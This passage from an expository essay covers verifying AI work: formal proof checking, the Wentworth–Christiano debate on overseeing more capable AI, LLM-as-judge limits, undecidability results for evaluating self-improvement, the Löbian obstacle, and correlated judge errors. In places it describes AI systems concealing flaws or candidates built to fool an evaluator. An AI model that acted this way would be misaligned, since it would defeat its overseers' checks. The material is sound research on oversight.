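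The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project at Imperial College London to formalise the theorem, compiled the code and checked it himself. He reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that this took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Lean's entire mathematics library, on a machine with 96 processor cores. Checking such a proof therefore takes a lot of computation, but it is routine work for a computer that could not have written any of the proof.

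The kernel is too simple to fill in missing steps, so the certificate has to be long. Wiles could leave out steps that any specialist would fill in, and could cite other people's theorems, but the agents had to write out every step, including the parts of the earlier literature that Wiles relied on. Until AI systems could do this quickly, few people had the time to use such a simple evaluator on a proof of this size.

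The classification of finite simple groups was an even larger case. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The classification lists every finite simple group, and these are the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a Lean version of 43.1 million lines.

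This work also tested how well human reviewers had checked the original articles. Most of the problems it exposed were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 were noteworthy departures from the published record that the team had to resolve. The most serious problem concerned a key step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof was wrong, although the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it by a different route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. A program with no understanding of group theory caught mistakes that experts had missed, but only after AI agents had translated the arguments into its language.

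### What the kernel cannot judge

A proof checker can accept a false proof if its own code has a bug. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits showed in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* that a bug in the proof checker Lean made a bogus proof of the theorem appear correct. The bogus proof was short enough to fit in a screenshot. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug. Anthropic had also run its much longer proof through two independent checkers, which helps because a false proof would have to exploit a flaw in each.

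Even a perfect kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone writing out Fermat's Last Theorem accidentally required n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2. No number meets both conditions, so the theorem would be trivially true and the kernel would accept a very short proof. People therefore have to read the statement and the definitions it depends on. Auguste Poiroux explained in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) that the team behind another AI-assisted proof had manually checked the critical statements and corrected those that did not match the mathematics.

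Checking a theorem's statement can take much less work than checking its proof. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a tool called Comparator to confirm that the statement matched the one-line version already in Lean's mathematics library. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is harder to read because it has to define every family of groups on the list, as well as the 26 exceptional groups that belong to no family.

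A formal statement can differ slightly from the one in the paper, as with OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication. Maier found that the Lean version covers only methods that add, subtract and multiply, while the main theorem in the preprint also allows division. Volker Strassen proved in 1973 that division does not improve the exponent over infinite number systems, but the Lean version also leaves out the exact minimum of n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted "the theorem" could easily miss these differences.

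The kernel also does not assess whether a theorem matters. It accepts 1 + 1 = 2 just as it accepts Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard wrote that the new proof "tells us essentially nothing" mathematically, because number theorists were already almost certain that Wiles was right. He thought it was important because it showed that AI systems could soon check current research in the same way. Acceptance by the kernel also does not mean that people understand a proof. When OpenAI produced a proof that extended his work on quantum games, the computer scientist Henry Yuen presumed it was correct because there was reportedly a Lean version. He added in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he would still need time to digest it.

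### Is checking easier in general?

These successes come from problems where people know how to write a certificate. In a 2022 online post, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that this makes the successes a misleading sample. He pointed out that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. People who think about P and NP can therefore conclude at most that checking is easier than finding for such problems, though they often conclude that it is easier in general.

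He offered a counterexample in which finding an answer is easy but no method can check every candidate. It is trivial to write a program that eventually halts, such as one that prints a word and stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts. Rice's theorem extends this to almost every question about what programs do.

Paul Christiano, who has proposed several ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, replied that an evaluator does not have to decide every case. Someone who wants a pile of sand more than six inches tall may struggle to tell whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches is tall enough, but can ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who wants a program that halts can reject any program whose behaviour is unclear, and the programmer can easily write another that obviously halts.

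Other readers pointed out that the counterexample leaves out the certificate. A person who writes a halting program on purpose usually knows why it halts and can include the reason as a certificate. Similarly, nobody knows of a fast way to confirm that a 600-digit number is the product of exactly two primes, but someone who made the number by multiplying two primes can supply them. An evaluator that requires a certificate will reject some good candidates, but it will not have to analyse arbitrary ones.

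Wentworth answered that the real difficulty is an adversary, not a borderline case. To confirm that software is secure, an evaluator has to rule out a successful attack from every possible input. A dishonest author could look for an unsafe program that seems obviously safe to the evaluator, so rejecting unclear cases would not help. He thought that reviewing a paper seems easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried the death penalty.

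Christiano replied that under such a penalty nobody would feel competent to write papers either. He argued that to delegate work to an AI system, people need only a meaningful chance of catching bad work. He agreed that finding a hidden flaw can be extremely hard, because an attacker can concentrate on one place while the defender has to examine everything. But a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has found it. Software is secure only if no input breaks it, so a single input that does is enough to show that it is insecure. People could therefore use a second AI system to search for flaws and check only what it reports, which is part of the reasoning behind proposals for AI systems to debate each other. He asked for an example of a security flaw that remains hard to recognise after someone has pointed it out.

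Another reader objected that confirming individual flaws does not establish that none are left. If people fix the flaws an AI system reports and it then reports no more, the software may be secure, or the system may have missed a flaw or concealed one. Christiano's method therefore depends on how well the system searches and on whether it reports what it finds.

Wentworth's final objection was that people would mostly fail to notice any such flaws, so the lack of known examples is very weak evidence that they are rare. He suggested looking at contests for writing deliberately obscure code. He also cited the unreliability of juries as a sign that ordinary people often cannot tell which lawyer has correctly exposed an error, though another reader replied that juries could be unreliable for other reasons.

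Christiano did not think any of this justified falling back on prior beliefs. He argued that researchers can measure how many hours and how much expertise people need to recognise a flaw, and can try to construct hard examples. They can also work in fields where the truth eventually comes out. For example, if an evaluator cannot follow an argument that a program is vulnerable, the person making the argument can demonstrate it by successfully attacking the program. Christiano had looked at entries from a contest for code with concealed malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone explained them.

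Wentworth was right that unnoticed failures leave no evidence by themselves, but Christiano's tests can provide some. The tests' main limitation is that people can plant only flaws they can devise, so the results may not carry over to flaws that a more capable system would devise. The history of mathematics partly supports both positions. The gap in Wiles's proof took specialists two months to find, and the faulty argument in the classification went unnoticed until AI agents tried to formalise it. Experts could recognise both errors once they were pointed out, but nobody had hidden these errors on purpose.

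Wentworth (2024) later extended his argument beyond software in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He claims that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find faults that he had not noticed but would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that customers overlook. He expects people who delegate AI safety research to AI systems to have the same problem, because they do not know which faults to look for.

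In the discussion below that post, he argued that most real-world problems are outside NP, such as choosing the best fridge for his long-term values. He could not write down a test for this. Even a formal proof that one fridge was best would not help, because he does not understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof makes the right assumptions about them. This is the problem of the intended statement again, but with no one-line theorem for comparison.

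Some readers replied that the fridge example has little to do with complexity theory, because the problems in that theory have exact definitions, and no amount of computing power would help someone who cannot define what they want. Another reader pointed out that a buyer doesn't need the best fridge, only one that is worth the money, and that people benefit enormously from products they could neither design nor fully inspect.

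That reply works if the evaluator can settle for less than the best option and a hidden fault is unlikely to do it serious harm. A self-improving program could often meet the first condition by rejecting every change whose benefit was unclear until it found one that came with a certificate. For example, it could use Freivalds' check to confirm that a faster multiplication routine had returned the right answer. But nobody has stated "more intelligent in general" in a form that a certificate could prove.

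## Can a simple test judge a whole system, not just one answer?

Even without a certificate, an evaluator can estimate how well a system performs by testing it on a random sample of tasks. The sample can be fairly small, and its size does not depend on how complex the system is. An evaluator that must be right about everything a program might do faces much stricter limits.

### How many test cases are enough?

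Suppose an evaluator has to compare M candidate programs. It draws n tasks at random from the kind that the winner will have to do, gives all of them to every candidate, and marks each answer right or wrong. Each candidate has a true success rate, which is the share of all such tasks that it would get right, and an observed rate on the sample. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved a limit on how far apart these rates are likely to be. For a single candidate:

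P(observed rate is off by ε or more) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

With M candidates, the chance that at least one observed rate is off by this much is at most M times as large. To keep that chance below δ, the evaluator needs 2M·e^(−2nε²) ≤ δ, which rearranges to:

n ≥ ln(2M/δ) / (2ε²)

For example, let ε be 0.02 and δ be 0.01. With a thousand candidates, about 15,300 tasks give a 99 per cent chance that every observed rate is within two percentage points of the true one. Any two candidates whose true rates differ by more than four points will then be ranked in the right order, and the top scorer will be at most four points worse than the best candidate. A billion candidates need only about 32,500 tasks, because n grows with the logarithm of M, but halving ε quadruples n.

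The formula contains no term for how large, intelligent or comprehensible the candidates are. For example, a few lines of code can generate factoring problems, check the answers, and pick out the best factoring program from a billion, even if that code could not solve the problems itself.

The guarantee depends on the labels (the marks of right and wrong) being correct. If they come from a faulty answer key, a larger sample only gives a more precise measure of how well each candidate agrees with that key.

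The tasks must also resemble those the winner will meet in use. Even a representative sample provides little information about rare disasters. If a program does something catastrophic once in a million tasks, a test of 15,300 tasks will miss it more than 98 per cent of the time.

Finally, the candidates must not be fitted to the test. A program that memorised the answers will get full marks and may be useless at anything else. If a generator has seen the tasks, M has to count every program it could have produced in response. There are fewer than 2^10,001 programs of up to 10,000 bits, so a test that covers them all needs about 8.7 million tasks. Drawing new tasks after the candidates are final is usually easier.

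A head-to-head contest avoids Mahoney's difficulty about IQs above 200, because it doesn't need a scale. Suppose one chess program scores 55 per cent on average against another, counting a draw as half a win. By Hoeffding's inequality, after 921 independent games there is less than a 1 per cent chance that the stronger program is not ahead. The winner can then become the standard for later programs to beat, and the process can be repeated far above the level of any human player.

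However, such contests measure only skill at the game being played. Their results can also be circular, as in rock-paper-scissors, where every option loses to another. A program that beats the current champion might lose to an earlier one, so a careful evaluator would keep old champions as opponents.

### Who supplies the labels?

Many tasks can't be graded with a single answer key because each candidate writes something different. Someone has to judge whether each summary is accurate or each piece of code is well designed. Testing a thousand candidates on 15,300 such tasks would take 15.3 million judgements, so developers often use an AI model as the judge, and sometimes to supply the labels they treat as ground truth. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), for instance, used human experts to score 15 of its 54 code samples and a model calibrated against those experts to score the other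 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures mostly measure agreement with that model.

A judge that is weaker than the candidates can rank them in reverse order. Suppose a judge model answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the evaluator uses its answers as the key. Model A gets the same 80 right and 10 more, while model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. Model A matches the key on 90 questions, the 80 that it and the judge both got right and the 10 that both got wrong. Model B matches it on only 85, so the better model gets the lower score.

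Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that on yes-or-no questions this reversal always happens when every candidate correctly answers every question that the judge gets right. Real models do not fully meet this condition. When the researchers ranked the ten best models of July 2024 using the answers of Llama 3 70B, which scored 79 per cent on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the order changed a lot but did not fully reverse. They also show that high agreement with the true labels does not guarantee a correct ranking. If an evaluator knows only that a judge's marks are right 85 per cent of the time, the evaluator can be sure of the order of two models only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points.

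A small set of true labels can correct the judge's scores. The evaluator compares the judge's labels with the true ones on that set, estimates the judge's error for each model, and uses those estimates to adjust the judge's scores on a much larger set. With enough true labels, this ranks the models correctly. The judge's usefulness then depends on how many true labels it saves.

In their main theorem, Dorner and his co-authors prove that a judge whose marks are right no more often than the model's answers can reduce the number of true labels needed by at most half, even if it supplies unlimited marks. The theorem assumes that the judge's marks are right at least half the time and that the answers to label are picked at random. It applies to every unbiased method, meaning one that does not systematically overestimate or underestimate the model's score.

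To see why the saving is so small, suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and the judge marks 900 of the 1,000 correctly. Even if the judge catches all 100 wrong answers, it must also have marked 100 right answers as wrong, so only half the answers it marks as wrong are wrong. The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's marks and the true ones, because the judge can reduce the number of true labels needed by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²). In this example ρ² is about 0.44, so the factor is at most 1.8. For any judge of this kind ρ² cannot exceed 0.5, which gives the theorem's limit of 2.

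In experiments on MMLU and on a set of chatbot conversations that experts had judged, using a model as a judge reduced the number of true labels needed by less than half, and often by much less. The reduction was larger only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. This fits a more general version of the theorem, in which a judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model it judges could reduce the number of true labels needed by up to a factor of 20. At the frontier, reductions that large are possible only where judging an answer is much easier than producing it.

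Methods that accept some bias are not subject to the theorem. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a judge catches real failures and how often it raises false alarms, and restrict both rates to ranges that the human labels support. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9 per cent. A version that treats the judge's confident and unconfident marks separately reduced it by up to about 30 per cent. These improvements are useful, but both versions still need true labels.

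None of this supports Mahoney's claim that a weak evaluator cannot identify a stronger system. A weak judge with enough true labels can rank stronger models accurately, but it cannot replace the source of those labels, whether that is an experiment, a human expert or the rules of a game.

### What no program can decide about all programs

A random sample measures average performance, but someone might instead want to know whether a program will ever do a certain thing, on any input, however long it runs. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, applies to properties that depend only on a program's behaviour, not on how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can always finish and correctly determine whether a given program has it.

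For example, suppose a checker could determine whether any given program would ever print the word "launch". Someone could take another program, suppress its output, and add an instruction to print "launch" when it finishes. The combined program prints the word if and only if the original halts. The checker could then determine whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible. The theorem rules out only a method that works for every program, and engineers often prove facts about particular ones.

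Moser and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to prove that no evaluator that always stops can correctly judge every proposed update. In their simplest model, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 and stops, and 0 otherwise, and the current agent scores 0. For any such evaluator, they construct a replacement that it misjudges. The replacement obtains its own source code, as Kleene's theorem allows, and runs the evaluator on it. If the evaluator accepts, the replacement outputs 0 and is no improvement, but if the evaluator rejects, the replacement outputs 1 and would have been an improvement.

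Moser and colleagues show that an evaluator cannot always do even the seemingly easier job of finding one improvement in a list of candidates that contains any, even if it can read the generator's code. Their generator lists one special candidate, followed by endless copies of the current agent. The special candidate runs the evaluator's search on this same list, then outputs 0 if the search picks it and 1 if the search does not. The search therefore either picks a failure or misses the only improvement on the list.

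Randomness does not help either. Suppose an evaluator tosses coins and has at most a one-in-three chance of judging any candidate wrongly. A deterministic program could try every possible sequence of tosses, calculate the chance that the evaluator accepts, and accept the candidate if that chance is at least one half. That program would never be wrong, which the first proof rules out.

Keeping the evaluator's code secret makes it harder for a generator to construct the special candidate, but that candidate still exists, so the evaluator is not guaranteed to always be right. Secrecy also tends to become less effective over time, because a generator can learn to predict the evaluator's decisions from which candidates pass.

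Moser and colleagues note that their theorems do not cover an evaluator that consults a person, because their model includes only computable procedures. But a person may still face the same problem. If a computer could in principle simulate that person, a candidate could contain the simulation and do the opposite of what the person expected.

These theorems show less about practical self-improvement than they may seem to. An evaluator can reject any candidate it cannot analyse, as Christiano argued about halting programs, and here that would include any candidate containing a copy of the evaluator. The special candidates are also very contrived, and misjudging one may do little harm. Candidates that exploit an evaluator's ordinary mistakes are a more practical danger.

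### How a measured score can rise while performance falls

Time limits restore the guarantee, but only for a time-limited score. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps, and the evaluator has a finite list of candidates. The evaluator can run each candidate for T steps and pick one that scores higher than the current agent. This procedure always finishes, never picks a program that fails by the time-limited score, and finds an improvement whenever the list contains one.

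The special candidate no longer works, because the evaluator needs more than T steps to test the whole list. A candidate that ran the evaluator inside itself would run out of time and score 0.

However, a candidate can do better within the time limit and worse without it. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which this happens every time. With ten tasks, the original program solves all ten correctly but exceeds the time limit on each, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. The first update solves one task quickly, eight slowly and one incorrectly. Its measured score is 1 and its true score is 9. Each later update continues the trade:

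| Updates accepted | Right and fast | Right but slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5 while the true score has fallen from 10 to 5. The evaluator has calculated the measured score correctly, and no candidate has tried to deceive it. Testing more tasks under the same time limit would not reveal the problem, because the test conditions would still differ from those that matter. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a much longer limit. In this example, that would expose the loss after one update, as long as the new limit allowed enough time for the slow answers.

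### Accepting only proved improvements

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) argues that a system that modifies itself indefinitely should rely on proof instead of statistical tests. A test that sometimes accepts harmful changes will eventually let many through unless it becomes stricter over time, and a stricter test also rejects more good changes. In one of the paper's calculations, a test is allowed to accept, on average, no more than one harmful change out of a million proposed changes. It can then accept at most about 87 good ones, while an evaluator that proves changes safe can accept about 500,000.

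The calculation assumes that the evidence about each change stays equally ambiguous, but an evaluator can run more tests to get more evidence. If harmful changes always have a true success rate more than four points below that of good ones, then by the earlier formula, testing each change on about 23,900 fresh tasks would give a 99 per cent chance of sorting a million changes without a mistake. Proof is more valuable when no sample of tasks would reveal the harm.

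The Gödel machine is the best-known design for a system that relies on proof. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber describes a machine that starts with an ordinary program for dealing with its environment and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its code, what it knows about the environment, and its utility function, which is typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The search program generates programs that would rewrite the machine, each with a proposed proof that running it now would give higher expected utility than leaving the machine unchanged. When it finds a program with a valid proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the search program itself.

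If the machine leaves its code unchanged, it keeps searching for a better rewrite. Suppose one rewrite would make the machine 10 per cent faster but prevent a later one that would double its speed. The machine adopts the first rewrite only if it can prove that doing so is better than continuing to search. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite it adopts globally optimal, given the axioms and the utility function.

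Because of this proof requirement, a Gödel machine whose axioms are true never accepts a change that lowers its expected utility, but it also ignores every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Schmidhuber attributes these failures to find a proof to axioms that are too weak or to a lack of time and memory.

Moser and colleagues show that in their model an evaluator of this kind misses infinitely many improvements. A candidate that outputs 1 improves on any program that never does so. If an evaluator could prove every such improvement, someone could determine whether any given program ever outputs 1 and stops. They would run the program while searching for a proof that the candidate improves on it, and eventually either the program would output 1 and stop or the search would find a proof. But no procedure can answer that question for every program.

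People regularly adopt changes because they worked well in trials. An engineer does not need to prove that a new cooling system will improve a computer before installing it. Schmidhuber was therefore too pessimistic about people when he dismissed worries about these limits by saying that, without a proof that a change is useful, "humans cannot do much either". The Gödel machine can use trial results only if its axioms already specify how to turn them into expected utility. The axioms also have to be true, and a proof cannot establish that. In a messy environment, finding axioms that are true and strong enough to prove that changes are useful may be harder than designing the changes.

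### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that demands proof has particular trouble approving a successor that reasons as it does. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that the action is good, and it considers building a faster successor with the same axioms and rule. The agent can read the successor's code and prove that the successor will act only when there is a proof that the action is good. But to conclude that the successor's actions will be good, the agent must also prove that everything its own axioms can prove is true.

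Löb's theorem, which the mathematician Martin Löb published in 1955, implies that no consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove, for every statement S, "if S is provable, then S". As *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states the theorem, if the system proves "if S is provable, then S", then it proves S itself. A system that could prove the conditional for every statement would therefore prove every statement, including that 0 equals 1.

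The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S". If the system can prove L, it can also prove that L is provable, and these two results together give a proof of S. Now suppose the system has proved that if S is provable, then S is true. It can then conclude that if L is provable, S is true. This is equivalent to L, so the system has proved L, and S follows.

Researchers call the resulting problem the Löbian obstacle. It applies even to the agent's present reasoning, as *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out, so the difficulty does not come from the successor being more intelligent. A system can often prove that a weaker one is sound, so the agent could build a successor with weaker axioms, but each generation could then prove less than the one before. According to *Vingean Reflection*, some later constructions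 allow an endless chain of successors, although the agent has to modify itself at every step to remain trustworthy to its past self.

Making it easier for an agent to trust its successors can cause the opposite problem. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) describe a procrastination paradox, in which faulty reasoning lets an agent put off an important task forever. Each day, for example, the agent might skip the task because it has proved that its successor will do it. The successor reasons the same way, so the task never gets done.

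A simpler way around the obstacle is to keep the original proof checker. *Paradoxes of rational agency* mentions letting the successor find proofs but not act on them. The original agent can check each proof before acting, so it never has to assume that the successor is reliable, but it does have to approve every action.

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) uses a fixed proof checker to control changes to a programming language. A person, a language model or a search program proposes a change together with a proof, and Lean's kernel checks the proof. In Amin's example, a change may give meaning to expressions that had none but must leave all existing results the same. The system accepted a change that made "(2 3 4)" mean 2 × 3 × 4, while "(+ 1 2)" still gave 3. It rejected one that would have doubled every numerical result. The rule protects existing results but does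 not require a change to be useful.

An agent that judges its successor by a sample of tasks avoids the obstacle, because it never tries to prove that the successor's reasoning is always correct. The obstacle may also be less serious for agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

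Demski and colleagues sketch proofs that certain agents that maximise expected utility would see no advantage in modifying themselves. The simplest proof assumes that the agent chooses its whole plan in advance and that the environment rewards agents only for what they do, not for how they think. They consider this result unsatisfying because such an agent never has to trust a later version of itself. Their proof for an agent that makes one decision at a time needs a further assumption, that its separate decisions always coordinate. They concede that this largely assumes the trust they wanted to explain. The proofs also don't address whether an agent could recognise a better design than its own.

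## What happens when a fallible evaluator picks from many random candidates?

An evaluator that relies on trials instead of proofs will sometimes accept a bad candidate. If a quarter of the candidates are good, an occasional mistake hardly matters. But a weak system that generates candidates at random may have to reject millions of bad ones for every good one, and each bad one is another chance to make a mistake. Selection is reliable only if the evaluator accepts bad candidates less often than the generator produces good ones.

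### The precision ceiling

Suppose a generator produces N candidates independently, and each is good with probability p. The chance that all of them are bad is (1 − p)^N. Coverage, the probability that at least one is good, is therefore:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 0.27, coverage is 27 per cent with one candidate and about 96 per cent with ten. As the number of candidates grows, coverage approaches 100 per cent for any p above zero. In this sense, Ashby's long random sequence contains all the answers.

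The evaluator still has to pick out a good candidate. Let τ be its true accept rate, the share of good candidates it accepts, and let f be its false accept rate, the share of bad candidates it accepts. The probability that a candidate is good and the evaluator accepts it is a = τp. The probability that the evaluator accepts a candidate, good or bad, is s = a + f(1 − p).

Now suppose the evaluator goes through the candidates in order and submits the first one it accepts. It accepts at least one with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N, and a fraction a/s of the candidates it accepts are good. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the probability of submitting a good candidate is the product of these two numbers:

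success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the success rate approaches a/s. This limit is the precision ceiling, the highest success rate possible with this evaluator, however many candidates it sees. More candidates make the evaluator more likely to accept something, but they don't change the chance that an accepted candidate is good.

For example, if τ is 0.9, p is 0.27 and f is 0.1, then a is 0.243, s is 0.316, and the ceiling is about 77 per cent.

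| Candidates | Coverage | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 24% |
| 5 | 79% | 65% |
| 10 | 96% | 75% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 77% |

With a single candidate, using the evaluator gives slightly worse results than using none, because it rejects a tenth of the good candidates and has no others to choose from. Iyengar measured a larger loss for an AI agent fixing real software bugs. When the agent had one attempt at each bug, submitting only the fixes a judge model accepted lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5 to 25.1 per cent. With more attempts, wrongly rejecting a good fix matters less because another may follow. Iyengar's planning method, which came close to the best possible choices, used no judge for one attempt, a lenient standard for two and a stricter one for four or more.

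### When good candidates are rare

The ceiling is easier to understand as odds. Before the evaluator looks at a candidate, the odds that it is good are p:(1 − p). Acceptance multiplies those odds by τ/f. In the example, τ/f is 9, so the odds rise from 27:73 to 243:73, a probability of 77 per cent.

Now suppose that only one candidate in a million is good, and that the evaluator has the same true accept rate of 0.9 but a much lower false accept rate of 0.01. Acceptance then multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by 90, but the chance that the chosen candidate is good still can't exceed about one in 11,000.

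*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) gives the average number of candidates before the first acceptance as 1/s, or about 100 here. The search will usually end within a few hundred candidates, and the accepted one will almost certainly be bad, because the generator needs a million candidates on average to produce a good one. Continuing past the first acceptance would not help, because by the time the evaluator had accepted one good candidate, it would on average have accepted about 11,000 bad ones and could not tell them apart.

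The false accept rate would have to be about 0.9 in a million for half the accepted candidates to be good, and one in ten million for 90 per cent to be good. If strong systems were rarer among the candidates, it would have to be lower still.

This replaces Mahoney's claim with a more precise one. The evaluator must reject nearly every system that falls short, but it doesn't have to be as intelligent as the systems it selects. If a generator writes random 1,000-bit programs and only one possible program is good enough, p is about 10^−301, and the false accept rate must be even lower.

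Such rates are sometimes achievable. For example, a wrong matrix has at most a 10^−306 chance of passing 34 rounds of Freivalds' one-in-a-billion check. Less exact tests can also work well together. If an evaluator runs four independent tests, each with τ = 0.9 and f = 0.01, and requires a candidate to pass all four, the ceiling in the one-in-a-million case rises from one in 11,000 with one test to 98 per cent.

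That calculation fails if the tests share a weakness. Suppose one bad candidate in 10,000 has a feature that makes it pass all four tests. The combined false accept rate is then at least one in 10,000, so the ceiling is at most about 1 per cent. Adding more tests with the same weakness would not raise that ceiling.

It is also hard to confirm that a false accept rate is low enough. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a million, someone would have to test the evaluator on about three million candidates known to be bad, and it would have to reject them all. Those candidates would have to resemble the ones the generator will produce.

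The alternative is to make good candidates more common. An AI model that has learned what plausible solutions look like does this. Cumulative selection does too, by building up a series of small improvements instead of relying on one enormous one.

### How real evaluators fall short of coverage

Iyengar compared coverage with majority voting on 128 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, using 10,000 attempts at each problem by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, reached 98 per cent. Majority voting, which submits the most common answer, stayed near 43 per cent. If a model's most common answer to a problem is wrong, more attempts make majority voting more likely to choose that wrong answer.

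Coverage also grew more slowly than the formula gives for a problem of average difficulty. The model solved 27 per cent of problems on a typical attempt, so ten attempts would have covered 96 per cent if every problem were equally hard. They covered only 61 per cent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. The formulas for coverage and success hold for each problem separately, with its own p, τ and f, and the overall rate is the average of the results.

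Mixing attempts from two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, gained only 1.6 percentage points. The gain would have been about 5 points if the models had failed independently, but they tended to fail on the same problems.

Two years earlier, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had found that false accepts limit what a weak model can achieve by trying repeatedly. They had models write short programs, accepted those that passed a benchmark's usual tests, and then tested the accepted programs much more thoroughly. Weaker models' accepted programs were more often wrong. For some weak models, even the accepted programs were right less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models. Those models could not have matched GPT-4o however many attempts they made.

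Stroebl and colleagues also considered the harm from using a faulty program. In the basic formula, success never falls as N grows, because submitting a bad candidate counts the same as submitting nothing. If a wrong program is worse than nothing, extra attempts can make the result worse. Problems that a model has not solved after several attempts tend to be the hardest, and a program that finally passes on one of them is more likely to be wrong. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even when computation was free. If mistakes were harmful enough, it could be zero.

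A stronger model's accepted work can be more reliable even though its mistakes are harder to detect. Iyengar found that, across 17 models that attempted the same kind of programming problem, stronger models' wrong programs were more likely to pass the usual tests. The false accept rate rose from 1.5 per cent for Vicuna-7B to 31 per cent for GPT-4o. But stronger models also produce fewer wrong programs. Suppose the tests accept every correct program, and a weak model is right 10 per cent of the time and a strong one 90 per cent. With those false accept rates, about 88 per cent of the weak model's accepted programs are correct, compared with 97 per cent of the strong model's.

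### When more judges make selection worse

If judges err independently, a majority vote makes a bad candidate much less likely to pass. For example, if each of nine judges accepts 20 per cent of bad candidates, the majority will accept only about 2 per cent.

Real judge models tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar examined how eight of them had judged 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems. On average, a judge accepted about 51 per cent of the wrong answers. If the judges had erred independently at that rate, about 15 per cent of the wrong answers would have been accepted by at least six judges. The actual share was a third.

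More votes can then lower the precision ceiling. Let T_k be the share of good candidates that a majority of k judgements accepts, and let F_k be the share of bad ones. For a given problem, k votes give a lower ceiling than one vote exactly when:

F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1

In words, voting does harm when it increases the acceptance of bad candidates by a larger factor than the acceptance of good ones.

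Iyengar gives an example in which 40 per cent of candidates are good. Judges always accept nine in ten of the good candidates and always reject the tenth, so extra votes don't change the results for good candidates. Of the bad candidates, 60 per cent are plausible enough to get each vote with probability 0.75, and the rest get each vote with probability 0.05. A single vote accepts 47 per cent of the bad candidates. A very large panel accepts almost exactly the plausible 60 per cent, because each of those wins a majority. Moving from a single vote to a very large panel therefore lowers the ceiling from 56 to 50 per cent.

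If each good candidate instead gets each vote with probability 0.6, a large panel accepts nearly all of them, while a single judge accepts 60 per cent. The panel still accepts more bad candidates than a single judge does, but the ceiling rises from 46 to 53 per cent. Voting can therefore help even when it raises the false accept rate.

On MATH-500, taking nine votes per candidate instead of one raised the acceptance rate by 5.2 per cent for wrong answers and 2.6 per cent for correct ones. The ceiling fell on 61 per cent of the problems, but the changes were small and the average hardly moved. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, voting lowered the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of correct ones by 7 per cent. With 64 candidates per question, this increased the success rate by 4.8 percentage points.

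In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judge models. By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, which is about 3.5 for these ten. Even a thousand judges with that correlation would carry less information than five independent ones.

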